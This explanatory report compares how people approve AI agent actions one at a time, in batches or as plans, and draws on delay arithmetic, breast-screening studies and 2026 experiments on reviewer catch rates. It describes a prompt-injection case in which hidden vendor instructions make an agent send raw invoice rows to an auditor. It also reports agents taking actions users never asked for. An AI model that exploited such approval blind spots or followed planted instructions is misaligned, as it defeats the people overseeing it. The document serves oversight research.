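# Approving an AI agent's plan or a batch of its actions, compared with approving each action

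## What a reviewer approves: one action, a batch or a plan

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software, for example to search files, run commands, send messages or change database entries. Most agent products can ask a person for permission before doing something risky, but they differ in how often they ask and what they show the person. An agent can ask for approval of each step, a group of steps, or a plan before it takes any step. Asking less often reduces interruptions, but it may let more mistakes through.

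### How an agent acts, and where an approval fits

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, such as "delete supplier record" and the record's number. Each tool call is one *action*. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next response. This repeats until the model makes no more calls.

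Approval happens after the model writes a tool call and before the program runs it. *Human in the loop*, from the documentation for LangChain's agent-building toolkit, describes how the software checks the model's response for tool calls that need a person's decision. If it finds any, it saves the state of the run and halts. Once the person decides, it runs the approved calls and, for each rejected call, sends the model a rejection message instead of a result. Because the state is saved, the person can answer a minute later or the next day. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a minimal example in which a customer asks to cancel order 123, the model proposes the cancellation, the run pauses, and the same run continues after someone decides.

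The *reviewer* is the person who decides, and a *checkpoint* is a point at which the agent stops for review. At each checkpoint, *waiting time* is how long the agent is idle before the reviewer turns to the request, and *reading time* is how long the reviewer then spends examining it. The reviewer may also be able to do more than approve or reject. For instance, LangChain lets reviewers edit a call before it runs, such as by changing the recipient of an email.

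### Forty actions under five schemes

Suppose a purchasing department gives an agent its supplier list and asks it to clean the list up. The agent arrives at 40 actions: 24 corrections to records, 10 emails asking suppliers to confirm their details, and 6 deletions of duplicate records. Four of the 40 are mistakes:

- Action 2 replaces a supplier's bank account number with an outdated one.
- Action 31 sends one supplier's price list to a competitor.
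- Action 37 deletes a live branch of a firm as if it were a copy of another branch.
- Action 39 deletes record 1187 as a duplicate of record 3512, although action 35 has already deleted 3512 as a duplicate of 1187. Either deletion alone would be right, but together they remove the supplier altogether.

Under *per-action approval* the agent stops before each action and waits for a decision on it. The reviewer gets 40 requests, one after another, and the 39th looks like this:

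```
delete_supplier(id=1187, duplicate_of=3512)
Approve? yes / no
```

Nothing in those two lines is wrong. A reviewer who looked up record 3512 at that moment would find it gone, and one who remembered the request from four prompts earlier might get suspicious. Per-action approval does have an advantage here, because the earlier actions have already run by the time the reviewer sees the next one. If the first deletion returns a warning about unpaid invoices, the reviewer can refuse the other five.

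*Batched approval* puts several concrete actions, with their arguments, before the reviewer at one time:

```
 2  update_supplier(id=1040, bank_account="...4471")
    ...
31  send_email(to="Harlow Ltd", attach="prices_denby.pdf")
    ...
35  delete_supplier(id=3512, duplicate_of=1187)
    ...
39  delete_supplier(id=1187, duplicate_of=3512)
```

Now the two deletions are a few lines apart, and a reviewer who compares them can see the problem. But none of the 40 actions has run yet, so the reviewer can't get a warning about invoices before deciding. The arguments on the screen also include the account number ending in 4471, but only someone who checks a recent invoice will know that it is out of date.

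A reviewer can decide on a batch in two ways. In an *item-by-item decision*, the reviewer gives a separate yes or no for each action in one sitting. In LangChain's default mode, for example, the agent pauses once per model response, lists every call that needs review, and receives a list of decisions in the same order. (LangChain now recommends pausing separately for each call and plans to make that the default.) OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* similarly describes a run that returns all of a turn's pending approvals in one list, and the reviewer can decide on some items and leave others for later.

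In a *merged decision*, the reviewer gives one yes or no for the whole batch. OpenAI's tool for operating a computer screen can produce a small one, in which a single approval covers a sequence such as moving the pointer and clicking. A merged decision would work poorly for the supplier list, because the reviewer could stop the four mistakes only by also refusing the 36 good actions.

In toolkits like these, a batch can include only the calls the model makes in a single turn. A model can list 40 calls in one response only if it can write them all without seeing their results. This is possible in the supplier job because the agent had the whole list at the start, but not in a job where step five depends on the result of step four.

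*Plan-level approval* moves the decision to before the work starts. The reviewer approves a description of intended steps:

> 1. Correct wrong addresses, tax numbers and bank details in about 24 records.
> 2. Email the suppliers whose details need confirming.
> 3. Delete duplicate records.

A plan is much quicker to read than 40 calls, and it is the best place to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, for example by planning to email suppliers the department wanted left alone. None of the four mistakes is visible in it. Even a sound plan leaves room for *plan drift*, a difference between the steps approved and the steps carried out. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how the coding agent Claude Code handles plan approval. In plan mode, the agent normally reads and explores but doesn't change the user's source files until the user accepts the plan. The user can accept it and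 let the agent work with few further prompts, accept it and still review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. Approving a plan can therefore replace later approvals or simply come before them.

A *standing rule* is an advance decision to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. The department might allow all corrections except those that touch a bank account number, and have the agent ask before every email and deletion. If two corrections touch bank details, the reviewer gets 18 approval requests instead of 40. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that an "ask" rule still leaves the user to decide on every covered action at runtime. A reviewer can also create a standing rule while answering a single prompt, by choosing "always allow". In OpenAI's toolkit, that answer can apply to the tool for the rest of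 the run.

Finally, the reviewer can look at *finished work*. Claude Code has a mode for people who prefer to inspect file changes afterwards in a diff, which shows old and new text side by side or line by line. This suits files because earlier versions are usually easy to restore. In the supplier job, a diff would clearly show the double deletion and a backup might restore the record, but Harlow Ltd would already have the price list.

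| Scheme | Exact arguments | Overall goal | Combined effects | Results of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Yes, for one action | Only if the prompt includes it | Only if the reviewer remembers earlier requests | Yes, for everything already run |
| Batched approval | Yes, for each action in the batch | Partly, since the list suggests it | Yes, within the batch | Only from before this batch |
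| Plan-level approval | No | Yes | In outline | Only from research before the plan |
| Standing rule | No, only a class or pattern | No | No | No |
| Review of finished work | Yes, as changes already made | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nothing is left to prevent |

### What existing products show

The table lists what a reviewer can see in principle under each scheme, but an actual prompt may show less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products and 59 academic papers as of April 2026, along with 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent runs, mostly for single actions. Claude Code asked about shell commands, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked about terminal commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature asked about calls to outside services. Since August 2026, an automatic check has reviewed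 Claude Code's shell commands instead of the user by default on most of its subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The other schemes are rarer. For plan-level approval, the survey lists ACE, a research design in which the user makes one decision on an abstract plan, and Devin, a commercial coding agent. With Devin, a person also reviews the finished code as a pull request, the usual way to propose changes to a shared codebase. For batched approval, the survey lists only IsolateGPT, a research system that groups related actions to reduce the number of prompts while keeping each action visible. This probably understates how common batches are, because Wang and colleagues count only bundles that get a single decision. They leave out lists in which the user decides on each item, which are the default in LangChain's toolkit and the normal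 pattern in OpenAI's.

Wang and colleagues also compared what the prompts contain. They found that the most informative displays, diffs and abstract plans, accompany file edits and plan approvals, while the most common prompt is a raw command on a single line. They call this the case where information is "shallowest". That is slightly overstated, because their own list includes the default prompts of Manus and ChatGPT Actions, which ask whether to allow an action and give no context. The raw command does contain the exact arguments, which a plan does not, but it leaves out the goal, the reason for the action and what else the agent is about to do. A reviewer who cannot read shell commands may not learn much from the arguments either.

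Asking about one action at a time doesn't have to work this way. Amazon Web Services asks for considerably more in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run so far. Course slides from UT Austin give a sample request to publish a quiz, with the student numbers, the opening and closing times and the conditions that must be met first. The slides add that "Approve deployment" would not be enough, and by that standard neither would "Delete duplicate records".

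The survey's information about products comes from public documentation, and documented settings do not always match behaviour. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026. Four of them relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, which fits the larger survey. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission setting and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, never let the user approve or deny anything. The Claude chatbot has three settings for each tool ("Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked"), but it created an email draft without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval". Observing which requests appear in use is therefore important when judging an existing set-up.

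### Counting what a reviewer catches

A *harmful action* is one that the reviewer would refuse if they understood its effect. The supplier job has 4 harmful actions and 36 harmless ones. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions put to the reviewer that they reject. The *false rejection rate* is the share of harmless actions that they reject. The *approval rate* is the share of all requests that they approve. It is the easiest of the three rates to collect because it doesn't require working out which actions were harmful.

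It is also the least informative. Here are two reviewers who each see all 40 actions and reject four of them:

| | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 of 4 | 1 of 36 | 75% | 3% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 0 of 4 | 4 of 36 | 0% | 11% | 90% |

Someone reading a log of approvals cannot tell A from B. A reviewer who has to make a single decision on the same 40 actions cannot do well, because approving them all makes both the catch rate and the false rejection rate 0%, and rejecting them all makes both 100%.

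Real figures need the same caution. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. That may well be true, but an attentive reviewer would also approve almost all the prompts if almost all the commands were harmless. A reviewer who approved 97% of requests could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones if one request in ten were harmful, as in the supplier job, but could have caught all of them if one in a hundred were. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans. This figure is just as hard to interpret, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code is also how users ask for changes to it. Some of those rejections must have come from people who wanted the job done differently and had spotted no danger.

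Approving 40 actions as one batch replaces 40 stops with one. If the reviewer reads the 40 lines as carefully as 40 separate prompts, the batch saves only waiting time, and the catch rate has no obvious reason to fall. It could even rise, because the reviewer can compare actions 35 and 39 in the same list. But the reviewer may also skim the list, in which case some of the time saved comes from reading less. Either way, the job finishes sooner and the approval log may look the same. Per-action approval is also an imperfect baseline, because 40 similar prompts in a row can cause *habituation*, a decline in attention to a kind of request after many like it. Tests therefore need to show whether batching can save time without lowering the catch rate.

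## Which part of the waiting time batching saves

Batching can reduce both waiting and reading, and how much of the saving comes from each depends mainly on how quickly the reviewer gets to each request.

### How the delay adds up

Suppose that N actions need approval and the agent puts them to the reviewer in batches of b. It then makes N/b requests. Each request waits for a time W before the reviewer turns to it, and the reviewer spends a time r reading each action. Altogether, the approvals delay the job by

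```
delay = (N/b) × W  +  N × r
```

Per-action approval is the case where b is 1. Larger batches reduce the total waiting time, (N/b) × W, because the agent makes fewer requests. The total reading time, N × r, stays the same unless the reviewer also reads each action faster.

The supplier job has 40 actions. Assume, for illustration, that the reviewer is busy with other work and takes four minutes to turn to each request, then reads for 20 seconds per action. Approving each action separately takes 40 waits of 240 seconds plus 800 seconds of reading, a total of 10,400 seconds, or nearly three hours. Batches of ten need only four waits, which reduces the total to 1,760 seconds, or about half an hour. If the reviewer skims the batches at 5 seconds per action, the total is 1,160 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for a reviewer who is already at the screen and turns to each request in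 3 seconds.

| | Reviewer busy elsewhere (W = 240 s) | Reviewer at the screen (W = 3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval, 20 s an action | 10,400 s | 920 s |
| Batches of ten, 20 s an action | 1,760 s | 812 s |
| Batches of ten, 5 s an action | 1,160 s | 212 s |

With the busy reviewer, batching saves 8,640 seconds at the same reading speed, and skimming saves another 600. With the reviewer at the screen, batching saves 108 seconds and skimming saves 600, so about 85% of the total saving comes from reading less. Approval time in this second case falls from 15 minutes to under four, mostly because the reviewer spends a quarter as long on each action, but someone who looked only at finishing times might credit batching.

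With these reading times, the two savings are equal when W is about 17 seconds. A team can find out whether its W is above or below that by logging when each request appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided. Without the opening time, the team can't separate waiting from reading.

Small batches save most of the waiting time, and much longer ones save little more. Batches of five remove 80% of the waiting, batches of ten remove 90%, and a single batch of 40 removes 97.5%.

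### How long requests wait

A four-minute wait may be optimistic. Programmers who ask a colleague to approve a code change face the same kind of wait, and *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) collects the norms of several organisations. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, while the Linux project warns contributors that a response can take more than a week at busy times. Kudrjavets and Rastogi add from their own industry experience that developers wait hours or days for approval even of one-line fixes. This fits the formula, in which each request adds the same wait, W, whatever its length. If each request for the 40 supplier actions waited one working day, approving the actions one at a time would take 40 working days and approving them in batches of ten would take four, with the 13 minutes of reading adding little to either total.

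A team can also shorten the wait directly. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a Microsoft bot that reminded people when they were holding up a code change and reportedly cut the time to resolve 8,500 changes by 60%. That time includes reading and rework as well as waiting, so the effect on W alone may have been different. But a 60% cut in W would save as much waiting as making batches two and a half times larger, without changing what the reviewer sees.

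The formula's least realistic assumption is that every request waits equally long. A reviewer who has just answered one prompt will often stay for the next. If the first request waits 240 seconds and the other 39 wait 3 seconds each, per-action approval with full reading takes 1,157 seconds, which is as fast as the skimmed batches. But the reviewer has to stay throughout, including while the agent runs each action and writes the next one. The formula also leaves out the time the first action in a batch waits while the agent writes the rest. That wait is usually short when the agent already has all its information, but it can be long if the agent has to do research between actions.

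The delay also excludes the time a reviewer loses to interruptions. If leaving other work and getting back into it takes c seconds per request, the reviewer spends (N/b) × c + N × r in total. With c set to 60 seconds as a placeholder, that is 3,200 seconds under per-action approval and 1,040 in batches of ten. Batching reduces the time lost to interruptions, again without requiring anyone to read faster. Kudrjavets and Rastogi mention context switching among the drawbacks of slow reviews, but they don't estimate how much time it takes. That must depend heavily on the work the reviewer was doing.

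### Which actions can share a batch

The formula lets b take any value, but a batch can hold only actions whose arguments the agent can write before any of them has run. Suppose the agent in the supplier job had to email suppliers for their bank details and then enter the replies. It could batch the emails and later batch the corrections, but it couldn't put both in the same batch because the corrections would depend on the replies.

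The longest chain of dependent actions sets the minimum number of times the agent must stop for approval. If 40 actions fall into four rounds, and each round needs results from the one before, the agent must stop at least four times. If every action needs the result of the previous one, it must stop 40 times and batching saves nothing.

A standing rule that allows harmless look-ups can shorten the chain of approvals. Often the result that a later action depends on comes from such a look-up, such as whether a supplier has unpaid invoices. Under this rule, the agent can do all the look-ups first and then propose the risky actions as a batch, with their arguments complete.

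The agent can also stage its work, carrying out the actions where they have no real consequences and putting them into effect only after the reviewer approves. It might edit a copy of the supplier list, change code on a separate branch or save emails as drafts. Staging gives the reviewer of a batch some of the information that would otherwise come only from approving each action separately. If deleting record 3512 from the copy produces a warning about unpaid invoices, the agent can show that warning beside the proposed deletion. The reviewer could also see from the copy that both records had disappeared after action 39.

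But staging can't supply responses from the outside world, such as a reply to an email that hasn't been sent. The staging area also has to be isolated. If a copy of the supplier list still sent automatic notices to suppliers, it would have real effects before anyone had approved them.

Actions can affect each other even when the agent can write all their arguments in advance, as deletions 35 and 39 do. Batches of ten keep them together, but batches of five would put action 35 at the end of one batch and action 39 in the next. It makes sense to group actions that touch the same records, even if that makes the batches uneven.

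Refusals create a similar problem. One action might change a supplier's address and another might email the supplier to say so. If the reviewer refuses the change but approves the email, the supplier gets a false message. The software needs to hold back any action that depends on a refused one and let the agent propose it again.

### One decision for the batch or one for each action

The delay formula gives the same result whether the reviewer decides on items one by one or all together, because it includes reading time but not the second or so needed to press a button. The two methods differ once the reviewer finds a mistake.

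If the supplier job is split into four batches of ten, action 2 is in the first batch and actions 31, 37 and 39 are in the last. A reviewer who spots all four mistakes and decides item by item refuses those four and approves the other 36. With merged decisions, the same reviewer has to refuse the first and last batches entirely. The catch rate is still 100%, but 16 of the 36 harmless actions are refused too, a false rejection rate of 44%. Proposing those 16 again in two batches would add 800 seconds at the busy reviewer's pace. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to let a doubtful action through, so merged decisions could plausibly lower the catch rate even among people who read every line.

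The mistakes in this example are bunched together. If one action in ten were harmful, scattered at random, 65% of batches of ten would contain at least one harmful action (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a perfect reviewer making merged decisions would refuse 61% of all harmless actions. If one in a hundred were harmful, the reviewer would refuse about 9% of the harmless ones. Merged decisions are therefore tolerable only when harmful actions are rare or the batches are very small.

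A single decision on a whole batch is better when carrying out only part of the batch would be worse than carrying out none of it. Suppose an agent plans to copy a contact's phone number from a duplicate record into the one it is keeping, then delete the duplicate. A reviewer who rejected the copying but approved the deletion would lose the number. Those two actions should get one decision, even if every other action in the list gets its own.

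An "approve all" button blurs the distinction between approving a batch and approving each action. The reviewer can refuse a single action but can also approve ten without considering any of them, and the log will contain ten separate approvals.

### What happens when experts read in batches

Breast screening has produced a lot of data on batches with item-by-item decisions. A specialist reads each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Recalling a woman corresponds to rejecting an action, so recalling a healthy woman is a false rejection. The reader's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers the reader catches, is a catch rate.

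*Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compared batch reading with interrupted reading, using records from 2015 to 2017. For ordinary digital mammograms, readers recalled 9.98% of women when working in batches and 11.3% when interrupted. They found 4.27 and 4.44 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a difference that was not statistically significant. For examinations that included tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers, batch reading lowered the recall rate from 8.30% to 6.98%, and detection again hardly differed (5.37 against 5.41 per 1,000).

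The drop in recalls is convincing, but the evidence on cancer detection is weaker than it looks. The rates imply only about 80 cancers in the two batch-read groups together, too few to rule out a moderate drop in detection. The examinations weren't randomly assigned to a reading method, and a detection rate doesn't count the cancers that readers missed. The benefit may also have come from reading without interruption rather than from grouping. That would still be a reason to gather approval requests and review them in one uninterrupted sitting.

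A much larger experiment tested whether attention fades within a batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, centres group 30 to 50 women into a batch for workflow reasons, and readers typically go through it without a break. If both readers tire while following the same order, they will be at their worst on the same women at the end of the batch. The trial therefore had the two readers go through some batches in opposite orders, so that one would be fresh where the other was tired.

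Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, and the recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%. Everyone in the trial read in batches, so the trial didn't test whether batching is better than reading one case at a time. The result is some evidence against a steep loss of attention within a batch of about 35 cases. In an exploratory analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. Over the same 40 cases, the share of women the readers wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

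Because many readers go through several batches in a row, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, could use the trial's data to study longer sittings. They could also count more of the misses, because they had records of cancers found within three years of screening. They followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with no significant change in sensitivity. The readers may have warmed up. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, found something similar in 121,652 tomosynthesis examinations. After they adjusted for differences between patients and times of day, the false-positive rate dropped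 from 11.5% to 9.4% within the first few cases of a batch, again with no significant change in sensitivity.

Norwegian data are less reassuring. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 150th case in a batch, the median reading time fell from 35 to 23 seconds and false positives fell from 5.4% to 4.3%. But estimated sensitivity also fell, from 88.6% to 85.9%, which means readers went from missing about 11 cancers in 100 to missing about 14. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the decline in the odds of a correct recall.

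This study also has weaknesses. It counted a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the same woman, so it excludes cancers that both overlooked, and radiologists could change the order of their cases. Even so, both its result and the English one are compatible with a small loss over a long sitting. The English margin of error includes a fall of roughly 15% in the odds of detecting a cancer over 140 further cases, while in the Norwegian model the number of cancers found falls by less than 10%, from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings.

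Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries become less willing to recall women as a sitting goes on. With a higher threshold, they recall fewer healthy women, and they miss more cancers only if some cancers look barely suspicious enough to recall. The English programme recalls nearly five women for every cancer it finds, so readers can recall a good deal fewer women before they miss many more cancers. If someone already refuses an agent's actions only when they look plainly wrong, any further reluctance to refuse would lead them to catch fewer bad ones.

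Both reviewers and mammogram readers look for rare problems, work at their own pace and make decisions that matter. But mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test and audit their results. They see the same four views of every woman and answer the same question each time. The supplier batch mixes corrections, emails and deletions, and nothing in it shows that the account number ending in 4471 is out of date. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to other kinds of vigilance work, although they consider self-paced radiology and pathology the most likely to be similar.

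The readers also sped up only modestly, by a quarter in England and by a third in Norway, whereas the skimming reviewer in the delay example cuts reading time by three-quarters. They made a separate decision about every woman, so their results don't support approving a mixed list with a single yes. Because one woman's mammograms don't change the meaning of another's, breast screening results can't be used to measure how much a reviewer gains from seeing actions 35 and 39 together.

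## Confirming each action: what reviewers catch

Per-action approval gives a reviewer the most chances to stop a mistake. But it is the safe option, and batch approval a compromise, only if people refuse most of the harmful actions they are shown one at a time. In experiments published in 2026, the catch rate ranged from one in seven to three in four, depending on what the reviewers saw, how often something harmful turned up and whether they were looking for it.

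### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers took part in a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated but had not been told which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

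The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic check that now replaces most of these prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode uses a language model to judge each risky tool call, and it aims to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

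| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and auto mode could each have vetoed commands, they would have stopped 943 between them, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it let through, so they would have been a poor backup to it.

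Testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but people who approve everything immediately also get through more prompts than people who read them, so the testers who reached the 50th prompt may have included more who had never been reading. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

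With this many testers, sampling error is small, leaving the overall catch rate between about 12% and 16%. A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own code and had no stake in the outcome. A developer who sees a command that would wipe their own project has more reason to stop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and many real mistakes are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Ownership would have to make a huge difference to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

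Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An automatic check may be particularly good at catching clearly dangerous commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a harder test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. Its August announcement still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real users.

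The August experiment doesn't report a false rejection rate for the testers or for auto mode, which matters because a tester who refused every prompt would have had a perfect catch rate. According to the March article, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode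 at every level of severity.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, as Anthropic advises, and their sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, with serious harm in ten of every 10,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 159 of 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all ten harmful ones in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports. Anthropic gives only the percentages, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. The controlled experiment is much better evidence that people miss things.

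### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users' 97% approval rate (Anthropic reported 93% in March) is even harder to interpret when harmful requests are very rare. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

```
approval rate = 1  −  p × c  −  (1 − p) × f
```

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of harmless requests approves 97.0% of all requests if they catch none of the harmful ones, and 96.9% if they catch them all. A team couldn't see that difference of a tenth of a percentage point in its logs.

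When harm is this rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse harmless requests. Users who refuse 3% of prompts refuse about 30 times as many as they need to for safety, presumably because they often want the agent to do something another way. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

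### Four approval screens

People may approve harmful actions because the prompt lacks the information they need, as well as through inattention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Six of the 12 requests broke a restriction the user had set, and six were harmless. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

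The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a single statement of what the action would do.

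| Screen | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 24.2% with the ledger, and the median decision time doubled. People using the ledger refused 37 more harmful requests than people with the short description, but only 7 more harmless ones.

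Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The study had only 20 people per screen, too few to tell whether arranging the facts differently also helps. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from an advantage of nearly 20 points to a disadvantage of nearly 4. Decisions seem to have been about five seconds faster with the ledger, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 11 seconds.

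Existing products mostly resemble the two weaker screens. Wang and colleagues found that the most common kind of prompt shows the raw command on a single line, which is roughly like the screen with exact arguments. People using that screen approved 43% of the unsafe requests.

Better evidence takes longer to read, but batching can make up for the extra time. The 40 supplier actions take about 11 minutes to read as short descriptions, at 16.3 seconds each, and about 22 minutes with ledger-style evidence, at 33.2 seconds each. For the busy reviewer who needs four minutes to turn to each request, approving 40 short descriptions one at a time delays the job by 10,252 seconds. Approving four batches of ten with ledger-style evidence delays it by 2,288 seconds, less than a quarter as long. This assumes that people read each item in a batch as carefully as they would read it alone, which Hossain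 and colleagues didn't test.

### Violations that no single action reveals

Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. A *local* violation is visible in the proposed action and its arguments, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. A *cumulative* violation is visible only when someone connects the action with earlier steps.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer could examine the request closely and find nothing wrong with it.

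The double deletion in the supplier job is a violation of the same type. Batching can expose it, but might not help with the invoices. Many set-ups allow steps like copying rows into a local file without approval, so a batch containing only the actions that needed approval wouldn't include the copying.

The ledger addresses this by showing the user's restriction word for word and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It doesn't label the email a violation, so reviewers still have to compare the restriction with the attachment's source. Reviewers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. These numbers are small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

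Hossain and colleagues gave the people in their study correct statements, but in actual use, software would have to produce them by tracking which files came from which. They tested such a tracker separately, and it detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It detected only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations when they removed its record of how files were connected, and 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps.

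The tracker can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, something unauthorised happened in 52 of 120 malicious test runs without automatic blocking and in 6 with it, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. That is a good trade, but the test assumed a complete record of the agent's activity. A reviewer who relies on the tracker's statement may also approve anything the tracker missed. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with deliberately wrong statements.

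### Why the catch rates differ

Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the share Anthropic's testers caught. Two other sources also give much higher figures than Anthropic's.

In the per-action part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people who didn't work in software chose whether to approve each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People refused 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions the task required, and they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which all but four people approved. Some of them may well have wanted that call even though the task didn't include it, in which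 case it wasn't harmful in the sense used here. Excluding the call, people refused 68% of the actions that went beyond the task.

The other source is a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions. The average player caught 66% of threats, but players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk. The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, so they may have known more than most people. But Anthropic's testers were professionals who probably knew enough to recognise dangerous commands, and they still let through 86% of those that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

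| Source | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | 66% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, per-action approval | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, four screens | 50% | 45.0% to 75.8% |

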